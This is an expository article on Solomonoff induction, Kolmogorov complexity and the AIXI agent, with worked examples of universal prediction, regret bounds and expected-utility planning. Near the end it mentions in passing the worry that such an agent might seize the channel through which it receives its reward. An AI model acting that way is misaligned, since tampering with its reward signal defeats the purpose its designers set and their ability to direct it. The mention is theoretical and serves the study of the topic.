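# Solomonoff induction, AIXI and universal intelligence as a compact formal core of intelligence

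## What it would mean for intelligence to have a short description

Solomonoff induction, AIXI and the Legg-Hutter measure come from the theory of universal artificial intelligence, which studies how an ideal reasoner would behave with unlimited computing power. Solomonoff induction predicts how a sequence of data will continue. AIXI is an idealised agent that uses such predictions to choose its actions. The Legg-Hutter measure scores any agent by a weighted average of how well it does in every environment that a computer could simulate, and AIXI has the highest possible score. Someone who knows some probability theory and theory of computation can write each of them in a line or two, but no computer can calculate any of them exactly.

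The one-line definition of the ideal reasoner suggests that general intelligence may have a compact core, a small shared mechanism that would account for competence across many domains. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who devised AIXI, saw no reason in principle why ideal rational behaviour should lack a simple description from which most traits of intelligence would emerge. He pointed to fractals and chemistry, where rich phenomena follow from brief rules. He also expected any model of human intelligence to be messy. The formula shows that the ideal has a short definition, but it does not settle whether brains or trained machines owe their abilities to something comparably small.

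### Where the ideas come from

Ray Solomonoff, who had taken part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that most people regard as the birth of artificial intelligence, published his method of prediction in 1964. He treated every computer program as a possible explanation of the data and gave shorter programs more weight. A year later Andrey Kolmogorov proposed measuring the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) credits Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin with starting the field. Leonid Levin did much to shape it in the 1970s. He is mainly responsible for the notion of program length that most researchers now use, and for the idea of penalizing a program for its running time as well as its length. His universal search of 1973 runs all programs side by side, and each extra bit of length halves a program's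 share of the machine's time.

Solomonoff's theory covered prediction but not action. In 2000, Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* combined it with decision theory to define the agent he later called AIXI. Shane Legg and Hutter then worked through a large collection of informal definitions of intelligence, and *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) turned what the definitions had in common into an equation for measuring intelligence. The theory is still studied, and a recent textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024), calls AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior".

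### Programs and Kolmogorov complexity

To a computer a program is a string of bits, that is, of 0s and 1s, and its length is the number of bits in it. A universal machine is a computer that can run every program any other computer can run, given a suitable translation. An ordinary laptop would be one if its memory had no limit. Fix one universal machine and call it the reference machine, U. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes U output x:

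K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

The string that repeats 01 a million times is two million bits long, but a program that prints it needs only a loop, the pattern 01 and the number 1,000,000, which takes twenty bits to write down. The whole program might be about a hundred bits long, and doubling the number of repetitions would add about one bit.

A record of a million fair coin tosses is half as long as the other string, but its complexity is almost certainly close to a million bits. This follows from counting. There are 2^1,000,000 possible records but fewer than 2^999,980 programs shorter than 999,980 bits, so fewer than one record in a million has a program that saves more than twenty bits. For nearly all the others, the shortest program is essentially a copy of the record with an instruction to print it.

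A string can look random and still have a low K. The digits of π do, because a short program can print as many of them as anyone wants. K also depends on the choice of reference machine, but switching from one machine to another changes it by at most a fixed number of bits, the same for every string.

Researchers usually require that no valid program be the beginning of another, so that the machine can tell where a program ends. If coin tosses determine the machine's input, the chance of producing a particular program of length l is 2 to the minus l. Because no program begins another, the chances for all programs add up to at most 1, so they can serve as weights that depend only on program length.

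### The halting problem and three grades of computability

Trying all programs in order of length until one prints x is not a reliable way to find K(x), because some programs run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the run will eventually stop. Suppose there were such a program, H. Then one could write another program, D, that takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, looping forever if p stops and stopping if p loops. When D runs on its own text, it loops if H's output is that D stops, and stops if H's output is that D loops. H is wrong about D either way, so no such H exists.

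Someone searching for K(x) may have found a program that prints x while a few shorter candidates are still running after a year. No general method can rule out that one of them will eventually print x. The searcher's estimate of K(x) can only come down, and it does reach the true value, but in general the searcher can't tell when it has.

Uncomputable quantities differ in how badly they resist. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, place the ideals of this theory on a ladder that logicians call the arithmetical hierarchy, and the lower rungs have plain descriptions:

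- A number is computable if a program gives it to any precision one asks for. π is computable.
- A number is approximable from below if a program gives estimates that only rise and that converge on it. The chance that a program made of coin tosses ever stops is such a number: run all programs side by side, and whenever one of length l stops, add 2 to the minus l to the total. The total never overshoots, but the size of the remaining gap stays unknown, because a program that has run for a century may still stop.
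- A number is limit-computable if a program gives estimates that converge on it, with no sign of how close they are. Divide one rising total by another and the ratio can drift up or down on its way to the limit.

Leike and Hutter liken the program behind a limit-computable quantity to an "anytime algorithm". One can stop it at any point and take its current answer, which is good if the program has run long enough, but there is generally no way to tell whether it has. Other quantities are harder still, and no ordinary computer can even approach them. Reaching them would take a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program halts. Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal no ordinary computer can approximate is useless as an answer to how learning should work, so they require any ideal to be at least limit-computable. This standard is fairly lenient, since it sets no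 limit on how long the approximation may take to converge.

### Belief, reward and action

The constructions also rest on a theory of belief. A prior is the probability that a reasoner gives to each hypothesis before seeing the data. Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior, the probability after seeing them:

P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data)

Here P(data) is the average probability of the data under all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and the prior probability that it is two-headed is 1 in 100. Ten heads in a row have probability 1 if the coin is two-headed and 1 in 1,024 if it is fair. Bayes' rule then raises the probability that the coin is two-headed from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. One can predict the next toss without deciding which coin it is. Averaging the two predictions, weighted by the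 updated probabilities, gives heads a probability of about 96 per cent.

A hypothesis with a prior of zero keeps probability zero whatever the data, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) shows how easily this can cause problems. Suppose a reasoner spreads belief evenly over every possible proportion of black ravens. Any single exact proportion, including 100 per cent, then has probability zero. After seeing a million black ravens and no others, the reasoner is still certain that not all ravens are black. Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that every hypothesis that might be true needs a nonzero prior.

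The prior also determines which hypothesis is preferred when several fit equally well. Legg and Hutter give the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which is typical of intelligence tests. The rule 2k gives 10 as the next number, while the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. A preference for 10 therefore has to come from what machine-learning researchers call an inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well. Program length is an attractive source of priors because it turns the vague preference for simple rules into a number.

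Acting well also requires expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with a game in which a player guesses how many heads will show when someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, a guess of one head is worth 50 cents on average, and a guess of none or two is worth 25. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, a guess of two is worth 81 cents. A player who does not know the bias has to learn it from the tosses and adjust the guesses to match.

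In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward, the guess is called an action, the fallen coins an observation and the money a reward. The agent and the environment take turns. A policy maps the history so far to the agent's next action, and an environment maps the history of actions to the next observation and reward, possibly with some randomness. Almost any task fits this loop, because the designer of the environment decides what earns reward. The agent also needs a horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards it counts. In an example Hutter gave in 2000, an agent plays a series of chess games and is rewarded only at the end of a game, for a win. If it counted only the next reward, that reward would be zero after almost every move, and the agent would play very badly.

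### Four things "compact" can mean

Chess also helps distinguish at least four senses in which people call intelligence "compact". The first is specification length, the length of a definition, whether or not anything can carry it out. The second is runnable program length, the length of a program that a computer can execute. The third is how much computation and data it takes to reach good performance. The fourth is whether a finished system's competence comes from shared machinery or from many separate pieces.

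A program that plays perfect chess by exhaustive search has a short specification, consisting of the rules of the game and the instruction to choose a move that leads to the best result one can force. The runnable program is also short. It tries every legal move, every reply to each, and so on to the end of every possible game, then carries the results back to the current position. A competent programmer could write it in an afternoon. The search eventually ends because a game is drawn after too many moves without progress.

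The program is short, but it would take far too long to run. With thirty legal moves at each turn and eighty turns in a game, there are about 10 to the power 118 lines of play. A machine that checked a billion billion lines every second would need about 10 to the power 100 seconds, and the universe is less than 10 to the power 18 seconds old. A better program would remember positions it had already judged, which would cut the work enormously but still leave it far out of reach. Hutter made the general point in 2000 that if the environment is fully known and everything is finite, one can find the best behaviour by going through all possible behaviours. He said this assumption "simply trivialized everything", but the difficulty remains in the running time.

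A short specification does not even guarantee that a program exists. K(x) has a one-line definition, but no program of any length computes it for every x. This weakens the comparison with fractals. The rule z → z² + c is short to state, and a home computer can draw the picture in seconds, whereas AIXI is short to state but cannot be computed. The length of the statement also depends on what the reader already knows. Legg and Hutter mention that Hutter had described AIXI at lengths of 2, 12, 60 and 300 pages.

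A general learner also needs data, unlike the chess program, since the rules of chess give that program all the information it needs. Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain and pointed out that it would start with essentially no knowledge of our world. It would need a teacher to guide it as it learned to see, speak and move from scratch, or it would run out of battery. The definition of AIXI includes none of what the robot would learn about vision or grammar.

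The idea of a compact core needs the last sense. Two programs might play fifty board games equally well, one using fifty separate stores of good moves and the other using a single search routine and fifty sheets of rules. Even if their play were identical, only the second would have a core. A change of task can reveal the difference. Legg and Hutter remark that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player under altered rules of chess, while Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat him in 1997, would be useless until people had reworked it. A program that searched exhaustively would need only the new rules, but it would take too much computation to run. Practical chess programs search less and compensate with knowledge specific to chess, such as opening libraries, tables of solved endgames, and rules for quickly judging a position. Limited computing power is therefore one reason to expect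 separate pieces in a real system, even where the ideal has none.

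## How Solomonoff induction predicts

Solomonoff induction takes the data so far as a string of bits and gives a probability for the next bit by averaging over every program that could have produced the string. Almost any question about the future can be put in this form by writing the data, such as weather records or chess moves, in bits. The method does not account for the time or memory the computation would need. Solomonoff first sketched it in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), warning that he presented few rigorous results. Levin supplied the exact framework around 1970, and Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) builds on Levin's version.

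### Random programs and weighted hypotheses

The reference machine U is monotone, which means it reads its program and writes its output one bit at a time and cannot erase a bit once it has written it. Its programs do not have to stop, so an instruction to print 1s forever counts as a program.

Fill the machine's input tape with the results of fair coin tosses and let it run. The universal mixture M gives every string x the probability that the output begins with x. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, writes this as a sum:

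M(x) = Σ { 2^(−length(p)) : U(p) = x… }

Here x… stands for any output that begins with x, and p runs over the minimal programs for x. A program is minimal if it consists of exactly the bits U has read when it writes the last bit of x, so the sum never counts the same program again with extra bits on the end. To predict the next bit, divide:

M(1 | x) = M(x1) / M(x)

Solomonoff induction can learn from past bits because the coin tosses serve as the program and not as the data. If they were the data, every string of a given length would be equally likely, and a thousand 1s in a row would give no hint about the next bit. As a program, the tosses need only produce an instruction to print 1s forever. If that takes 30 bits, M gives a thousand 1s a probability of at least 2^−30, compared with 2^−1000 if the tosses were the data. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007)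 points out that a uniform distribution also underlies the "no free lunch" theorems, which rule out universal learners. He argues that passing this distribution through a universal machine defeats the theorems' negative implications.

M has a second form, as a weighted sum over hypotheses:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(i)) × ν_i(x)

Each i is a hypothesis, length(i) is the number of bits needed to specify it to U, and ν_i(x) is the probability it gives to data that begin with x. The two forms agree because the first bits on U's tape specify a machine, which U then simulates on the rest of the tape, which is still random. The tape begins with the code for machine i with probability 2^(−length(i)), and machine i then prints something that begins with x with probability ν_i(x). Multiplying these two probabilities and summing over all machines gives M(x). A hypothesis that involves chance is a machine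 that uses the remaining tosses as its source of randomness. For a fair coin, the machine copies its input to its output. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses this construction. Many papers instead weight each hypothesis by 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is its Kolmogorov complexity, and the result then matches M up to a constant factor.

In ordinary probability, the chance of x followed by 0 and the chance of x followed by 1 add up to the chance of x. For M they add up to less, which makes M a semimeasure. Some programs print x and then either stop or run forever without printing another bit, so their share of the probability goes to neither continuation. Nobody can exclude all these programs, because no algorithm can identify all of them. Levin therefore kept them, which gave him a class of hypotheses that an algorithm can list.

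Some writers interpret the missing probability as the chance that the sequence, or even the universe, ends. Sterkenburg finds this hard to reconcile with the claim that bits can encode any prediction problem, since they could then encode the end of the universe too. He regards the semimeasure as mainly a formal necessity. Solomonoff described a normalised version, which rescales the two probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1.

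### A worked example with four hypotheses

Suppose U could express only four hypotheses, with the lengths in the table. The lengths are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as for the full mixture.

| Hypothesis | Length in bits | Weight | Share of belief after 111 | Share of belief after 1110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all ones | 2 | 1/4 | 0.84 | 0 |
| repeat 10 | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| fair coin | 3 | 1/8 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
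| repeat 1110 | 5 | 1/32 | 0.11 | 0.80 |

After the data 111, Solomonoff induction multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to 111. That probability is 1 for "all ones" and "repeat 1110", 1/8 for the fair coin, and 0 for "repeat 10". In units of 1/64, the products are 16 for "all ones", 2 for "repeat 1110", 1 for the coin and 0 for "repeat 10", a total of 19. "All ones" predicts that the next bit is a 1, "repeat 1110" predicts a 0, and the coin gives each a probability of 1/2. The probability of a 1 is therefore (16 + 0.5)/19, or about 0.87.

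If the next bit is a 0, "all ones" is ruled out. The coin gave the 0 a probability of one half, so it drops to 0.5 units, while "repeat 1110" keeps its 2 units and now has 0.8 of the belief. The probability that the following bit is a 1 is then 0.9, with 0.8 coming from "repeat 1110" and 0.1 from the coin, which gives a 1 half of its remaining 0.2. "Repeat 1110" started with a quarter of the coin's weight because it takes two more bits to specify. It caught up after two bits of data because the coin's product halves with every bit, while the product for a correct deterministic rule stays the same.

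### Dominance and the regret bound

M is a sum of terms, none of them negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them. For every hypothesis ν in the mixture and every string x,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−length(ν)) × ν(x)

This is dominance, and nearly everything else in the theory of prediction follows from it. To see what it implies, one needs a way to score predictions. The usual choice is log loss: a predictor that gave probability q to the bit that actually came loses −log₂ q bits. It loses nothing if it was certain and right, 1 bit if it gave a probability of one half, and 3 bits if it gave one eighth. The probabilities of successive bits multiply to the probability of the whole string, so the losses add up to −log₂ of that probability. The regret of M against ν on the data x is therefore

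log₂ ν(x) − log₂ M(x) ≤ length(ν)

Taking logarithms of both sides of the dominance condition gives the inequality. M's total loss exceeds ν's by at most the length of ν's program, however long the data sequence is. The proof does not depend on where the data come from, and Ebtekar and colleagues note that an adversary may choose them.

On the string 1110, the four-hypothesis mixture gives a total probability of 5/128, so it loses 4.68 bits. "Repeat 1110" loses nothing, and the bound allows a regret of 5 bits. The four losses are 1.093, 0.585, 0.074 and 2.926 bits, and most of the total comes from the final 0, to which the mixture gave a low probability. The first loss is more than a bit because the four weights add up to only 17/32. The rest of the probability goes to neither 0 nor 1, as it does for programs that stop producing output. If the pattern 1110 continued forever, the total loss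 would approach 5 bits without reaching it.

The regret can also equal the bound. The sequence 1101 rules out every program except the coin, and the mixture's loss is 7 bits while the coin's is 4. The regret is therefore 3 bits, the length of the coin program.

The longer the rival program, the more data it takes before the bound is informative. Against a program of 10,000 bits, the mixture loses at most a hundredth of a bit more per prediction, on average, over a million bits of data. Over the first 5,000 bits the bound is useless, since a predictor that always assigns probability one half would lose only 5,000 bits in total. A program's length includes any data it stores, so the length of a trained neural network includes all its weights. A program that stored an entire random record would predict that record perfectly, but it would be about as long as the record.

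Ebtekar and colleagues sharpen the result by showing that, up to a constant, the regret is at most the information about the data that the rival's code contains and the mixture lacks. Padding the rival's code with a million random bits unrelated to the data gives it no advantage, and the sharper bound does not count them.

### The convergence theorem

The regret bound compares M with other predictors. Solomonoff's theorem, published in 1978, compares it with the truth. Suppose the data come from a source μ, a probability distribution that some program can compute. At step t, let m_t be the probability that M gives to a 0 as the next bit, and u_t the probability that the source itself gives. Then

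E[(m₁ − u₁)²] + E[(m₂ − u₂)²] + … ≤ ½ × ln 2 × K(μ) + c

E is the average over all the sequences the source might produce, K(μ) is the source's Kolmogorov complexity, and c is a constant that does not depend on the source. The infinite sum on the left has a finite upper bound, so the differences must shrink to zero with probability 1. This holds for every computable source, and M does not need to be given the source in advance.

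The proof also relies mainly on dominance, which keeps the average of ln(μ(x)/M(x)) below about K(μ) × ln 2, however long x is. That average is a sum of one term per step, and by a standard inequality, each term is at least twice the squared difference between the two predictions.

For a source with a 100-bit program, ignoring the constant, the total expected squared error of the mixture M over the whole future is at most about 35. The expected number of times M's probability is off by more than 0.1 is therefore at most about 3,500. Hutter's 2007 paper extends the guarantee to decisions in which each mistake carries a loss between 0 and 1. If a predictor that knew this source exactly would still lose 10,000 in total because of chance, a predictor using M would lose at most about 12,500. If the informed predictor would lose a million, M's loss would be at most about 2.4 per cent higher.

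When the source always produces the same sequence, such as the digits of π, a simpler argument works. The probability M assigns to the data so far can only fall as the data grow, but the program for the sequence keeps it above a fixed positive number. It must therefore level off, so the probability M assigns to the correct next digit approaches 1.

M also solves the problem with the black ravens, where spreading belief evenly over the possible proportions gave a prior of zero to the hypothesis that all ravens are black. A program that prints 1s forever has positive weight in M, and its share of the total weight grows with every black raven observed. Laplace's rule, which spreads belief evenly over the proportions, gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) to another success after n successes and no failures. Laplace applied it to 5,000 years of sunrises and put the chance of no sunrise tomorrow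 at 1 in 1,826,215. Under his rule, though, the probability that the sun will always rise stays at zero after any number of sunrises, whereas under M it tends to 1 as sunrises accumulate.

The theorem limits the total error, but the errors can come at any time. Hutter writes of the large deviations in the 2005 paper, "Nothing can be said for which t these deviations occur." Suppose a source prints 1s for some enormous number of steps and 0s from then on. If that number has a short description, so does the source, but M may still predict 1s almost perfectly until the switch and then get the first 0 wrong.

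M makes some allowance for such switches. Hutter shows that after n ones, M gives a 0 a probability of 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. This probability is higher when n has a short description, so M gives a higher probability to a change at 2^20 than to one at a typical number nearby. Hutter calls such values of n "magic numbers" and concedes that they look odd. In their defense, he notes that people expected software to fail at the turn of the year 2000, and that the number of cells in an early embryo follows the powers of two. Nothing happens on most round dates, but the total bound limits how often M can give a high probability to a change that doesn't come.

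He also gives a bound on the errors still to come after n observations. It depends on how much more information is needed to specify the source, given the data so far. Suppose a source repeats one image that takes a million bits to describe. The original bound allows about a million errors, but after M has seen the image once, the new one allows only a few. Someone who does not know the source still cannot use the new bound to tell when only a few errors remain, because calculating it requires knowing how much information is missing.

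### The assumption of a computable world

Solomonoff's theorem requires the source to be computable. The source can still be random, like a die or a noisy weather model. But a coin would not qualify if its chance of heads were a number that no program can calculate. Most real numbers are of this kind, since there are far more real numbers than programs.

The main argument for the assumption is the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a computer could simulate any physical process. If the thesis is true and the data come from the physical world, some program in the mixture describes their source. Hutter thinks the class of computable sources is large enough for practical purposes, since finding a physical system outside it would overturn the thesis.

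Sterkenburg is less comfortable with the assumption. He grants that it is very general but still calls it inductive, and he finds the thesis hard to evaluate. He cites the philosopher Colin Howson, who held that every prior rests on assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others, and that nobody can justify them in an absolute sense. On that view, M still has a prior, though a very wide one. Sterkenburg also repeats a 1985 quip by the statistician Mark Schervish that nature is not, to Schervish's knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are."

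One reply is to apply the restriction to the statisticians. Whatever nature does, people can only use prediction methods that a computer can carry out, and the regret bound implies that, on any data, the mixture does well if any of those methods does. Sterkenburg compares this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which claimed only that induction works if any method does. But a computer cannot carry out the mixture itself. Ebtekar and colleagues similarly argue that nobody need worry about doing worse than a clairvoyant predictor that no one could build. They also use the physical Church-Turing thesis, but apply it to the engineer, whom they treat as an algorithm with limited information.

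M can converge even when the source is not computable. It converges for the coin with an uncomputable bias because the mixture includes computable predictors such as Laplace's rule, which can learn any bias, and dominance ensures that M predicts almost as well as they do. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a coin of this kind as an example. But the total error no longer has a fixed ceiling and can grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

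*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) shows that M can fail to learn a simple pattern when the rest of the sequence is arbitrary. In its sequences, every even bit copies the odd bit before it, and the odd bits can be anything. A person would soon spot the pattern and predict the even bits, yet for some of these sequences M's probability for the correct even bit does not converge to 1. The regret bound still holds because it limits only the total loss, and M must make up on the odd bits for nearly everything it loses on the even ones. The normalised version of M does learn the even bits, so the probability that leaks away in a semimeasure can affect what M learns.

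### What the formula presupposes

The definition M(x) = Σ { 2^(−length(p)) : U(p) = x… } takes about two dozen symbols, but U stands for a whole universal machine and the sum covers infinitely many programs. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) describes the machine's tapes, the probabilities that a machine induces on strings, an encoding of machines as bits, and the meaning of universality before it defines M. The choice of U is the definition's only free parameter, and two people who choose differently can get different predictions from the same data.

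The choice of weights, which favors short programs, is also an assumption. Dominance would hold with any positive weights whose total is at most 1, and Sterkenburg doubts that the preference for short programs contributes anything to M's success as a predictor. Hutter cautioned that nobody should expect to grasp the full meaning of his one-line formula for AIXI from so compact a form.

The symbol x stands for the entire record of past data, which may be billions of bits long. Like the robot controlled by AIXI, M starts with no knowledge of the world, so any prediction it makes about ravens or sunrises must be based on that record.

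## How AIXI turns prediction into action

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence that the predictor cannot affect. An agent's actions change what it sees next, so it has to predict the consequences of each possible action and compare them. Decision theory finds the best action when the probabilities of those consequences are known. In AIXI, Hutter combined it with Solomonoff's theory, which supplies probabilities when the true ones are unknown.

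### The equation from the inside out

The agent lives for m steps. At each step i it takes an action a_i and then receives an observation o_i and a reward r_i, which together make up a percept. After k − 1 steps, the simplest version of AIXI chooses its next action by this rule:

a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] × Σ { 2^(−length(q)) : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m }

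The sum at the far right is like the one that defines M, except that U now receives the agent's actions as well as the program q, and must write a percept in response to each action before reading the next. Each q therefore describes a world the agent might be in.

The sum includes only programs that output the whole list of percepts, from o_1r_1 to o_mr_m. The agent has already received the first k − 1 percepts, so programs that would have produced different ones drop out. Hutter points out that AIXI learns by this elimination, and the formula needs no other learning rule. The later percepts are hypothetical. For each possible future, the sum gives the combined weight of the programs that fit the past and produce that future. Dividing by the weight of all programs that fit the past would turn this into a probability, but the formula can leave out this step because it would scale the value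 of every action by the same factor. As in M, chance enters through programs that differ only in their random bits.

The bracket adds up the rewards from now until the end of the agent's life. It leaves out past rewards because no action can change them.

The rest of the formula computes a plan backwards from the last step. For that step, the agent averages the total reward over the percepts each action might bring and picks the action with the highest average. For the step before, it averages again, assuming it will respond to each percept with the best action, and so on back to the present. The exhaustive chess program of the first section works similarly, except that it assumes the opponent's best reply where AIXI takes an average. The argmax at the front returns the best action instead of its value. When the next percept arrives, the agent repeats the whole calculation with the actual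 percept in place of the hypothetical ones.

With names for the parts, the formula shrinks further:

a = argmax_a Q*_ξ(h, a)

Here h is the history and ξ is the universal mixture of environments. Q*_ξ(h, a) is the average future reward, under ξ, if the agent takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards.

### Two levers

Suppose only two environments fit the agent's history, and the agent can pull lever L or lever R. L gives a reward of 0.6 in both environments, while R gives 0 in environment 1 and 1 in environment 2. The program for environment 2 is one bit longer, so it has half the weight. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 2/3 for environment 1 and 1/3 for environment 2.

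With two pulls left, pulling L twice earns 1.2. Starting with R earns 2 in environment 2, where the agent pulls R again, and 0.6 in environment 1, where it switches to L. The weighted average is 1.07, so AIXI pulls L. With four pulls left, the main plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| L four times | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.40 |
| R four times | 0 | 4 | 1.33 |
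| R once, then L three times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.13 |
| R once, then whichever lever pays more | 1.8 | 4 | 2.53 |

AIXI now tries R first, even though its formula has no term for curiosity or exploration. The first pull of R earns only 0.33 on average, but it reveals which environment the agent is in, and the agent can use that information in its three remaining choices.

This is also why the averages and maxima have to alternate. If the agent had to fix all four actions in advance, the last plan in the table would be unavailable, and the best plan would be L four times. If it could choose after learning which environment it was in, it would earn 2.93 on average, more than any real agent can expect. Alternating them lets each choice depend only on what the agent has seen by then.

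Trying R increases expected total reward when the number of pulls left is more than one and a half times the ratio of the weights. The ratio here is 2, so AIXI tries R if it has more than three pulls left. If the program for environment 2 were ten bits longer than the other program, the ratio would be 1,024, and AIXI would try R only if it had more than 1,536 pulls left. How much AIXI explores therefore depends on program lengths, and some priors stop it from exploring at all.

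Many versions of the theory replace the fixed lifetime with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, and multiply each reward by γ once for every step of delay. With the original weights and no end to the game, AIXI tries R whenever γ is greater than 2/3.

### What "optimal" means here

No policy has a higher average reward than AIXI under AIXI's own mixture, because the formula picks the policy with the highest average. The weights in the average are the agent's prior, so an agent with another prior may act differently and be just as optimal by its own standard. For example, if environment 2 had a weight of 1/10, four pulls of L would be the best plan.

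Other results don't build the prior into the standard in this way. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) lists several, including that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In the lever game, pulling L four times and trying R first are both Pareto optimal, since one earns more in environment 1 and the other earns more in environment 2, so choosing between them still requires the weights.

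AIXI is also "self-optimising". If some policy eventually acts as well in every environment of a class as if it had known the environment all along, AIXI with a mixture over that class does too. Such a policy can exist only where mistakes are reversible. For example, suppose an agent must choose between two doors, one leading to a reward of 1 at every step and the other to a reward of 0, with no way back. In a second environment the doors are swapped. No policy can choose correctly in both, because the agent learns which environment it is in only after it has chosen. The class of all computable environments contains both of these, so no policy is self-optimising there.

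AIXI's predictions also become accurate only for the actions it takes. In the game with two pulls, the agent correctly predicts 0.6 each time and never learns what reward R would have given.

These results fall well short of Hutter's expectation that most traits of intelligence will emerge from the formula. Its alternating maxima and averages amount to planning, and its mixture lets the agent generalise. Hutter notes that logic is absent, but he expects the agent to learn logical reasoning, and creativity too, if they help it collect reward. He also concedes that most of these claims still need proof. Even for plain prediction, where one would expect AIXI to do as well as M if its reward depended on being right, he reports only weak and limited results. For most abilities, then, the claim that they emerge from the formula rests on the argument that the best agent must have whatever abilities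 the best score requires. That may well be true of the ideal agent, but it doesn't explain how those abilities would work or what it would take to build them.

### Why expected utility

AIXI judges a gamble by its average payoff. A cautious person might look at the worst case instead. The usual defence of averages is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, that is, lists of outcomes with known probabilities, and it starts from four axioms:

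- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place, and likewise for any other chance.

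Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms acts as though they assigned each outcome a number, called its utility, and always chose the lottery with the highest average utility. These numbers are unique except for the choice of unit and zero point.

The case for transitivity is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would keep paying a little for each swap until their money ran out. Independence is more controversial. Many people prefer a certain million dollars to a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. Both options in the first choice include an 89 per cent chance of a million, and removing it from each gives the second choice, so independence rules out this combination of preferences.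 The economist Maurice Allais, who devised the example, thought the axiom was at fault.

The four axioms give only part of AIXI, because they do not determine the utility. Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if its four pulls total at least 2, and 0 otherwise. Pulling L four times always reaches 2, while trying R first succeeds one time in three, so this agent never pulls R. It satisfies the axioms as well as AIXI does. Using the sum of rewards as the utility is a further assumption. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that other researchers have found axioms that lead to a sum of rewards, but that these results usually assume environments with a simpler structure than AIXI's.

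The axioms also take the probabilities as given. The statistician Leonard Savage later showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences, but his theorem allows any coherent prior. Neither result gives a reason to prefer weights of 2 to the minus program length, so that choice has to rest on the arguments for Solomonoff induction.

### The reward is an input

AIXI's formula includes a reward, r, but doesn't specify what earns it. For an imagined robot controlled by AIXI, Hutter suggests some mixture of its battery level, the condition of its body, and rewards and punishments from its teachers, but someone has to work out that mixture. The reward for chess can be described in one sentence plus the rules of the game, but nobody has a comparably short description of what a good doctor or a good government does. The one-line formula describes how to pursue a goal,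 so any measure of its length should also count the description of the goal. A later section discusses the worry that such an agent might seize the channel through which it receives its reward.

Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with a utility for each possible history of actions and percepts. Their class of agents includes Laurent Orseau's earlier knowledge-seeking agents, which seek surprising observations and need no reward signal. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists whenever the utility is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make little difference to it. Without that condition there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent gets a utility of 1 − 1/n for pressing a button at step n and nothing for never pressing it, it always does better to wait one more step, but if it waits forever it gets nothing.

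Defining utility over whole histories raises a question that summing rewards had hidden, which is how to value a history that breaks off. This can happen because some programs in the mixture stop producing percepts, so part of the probability is lost, as it is in M. In an example from the paper, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and carries no risk of this. Action 2 gives 2, but each time there is an even chance that no further percept ever arrives. Rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The standard formula assigns zero value to the lost probability, so always taking action 1 has value 1 and always taking action 2 has value 2/3.

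One can read the loss as the probability that the agent dies, with death worth zero. The choice of zero point then affects which action the agent prefers, although it is arbitrary in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Subtracting 3 from every reward makes the safe action worth −2 and the dangerous one −1/3, so the agent now prefers the action that risks death. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work that found suicidal behaviour in agents whose rewards are all negative.

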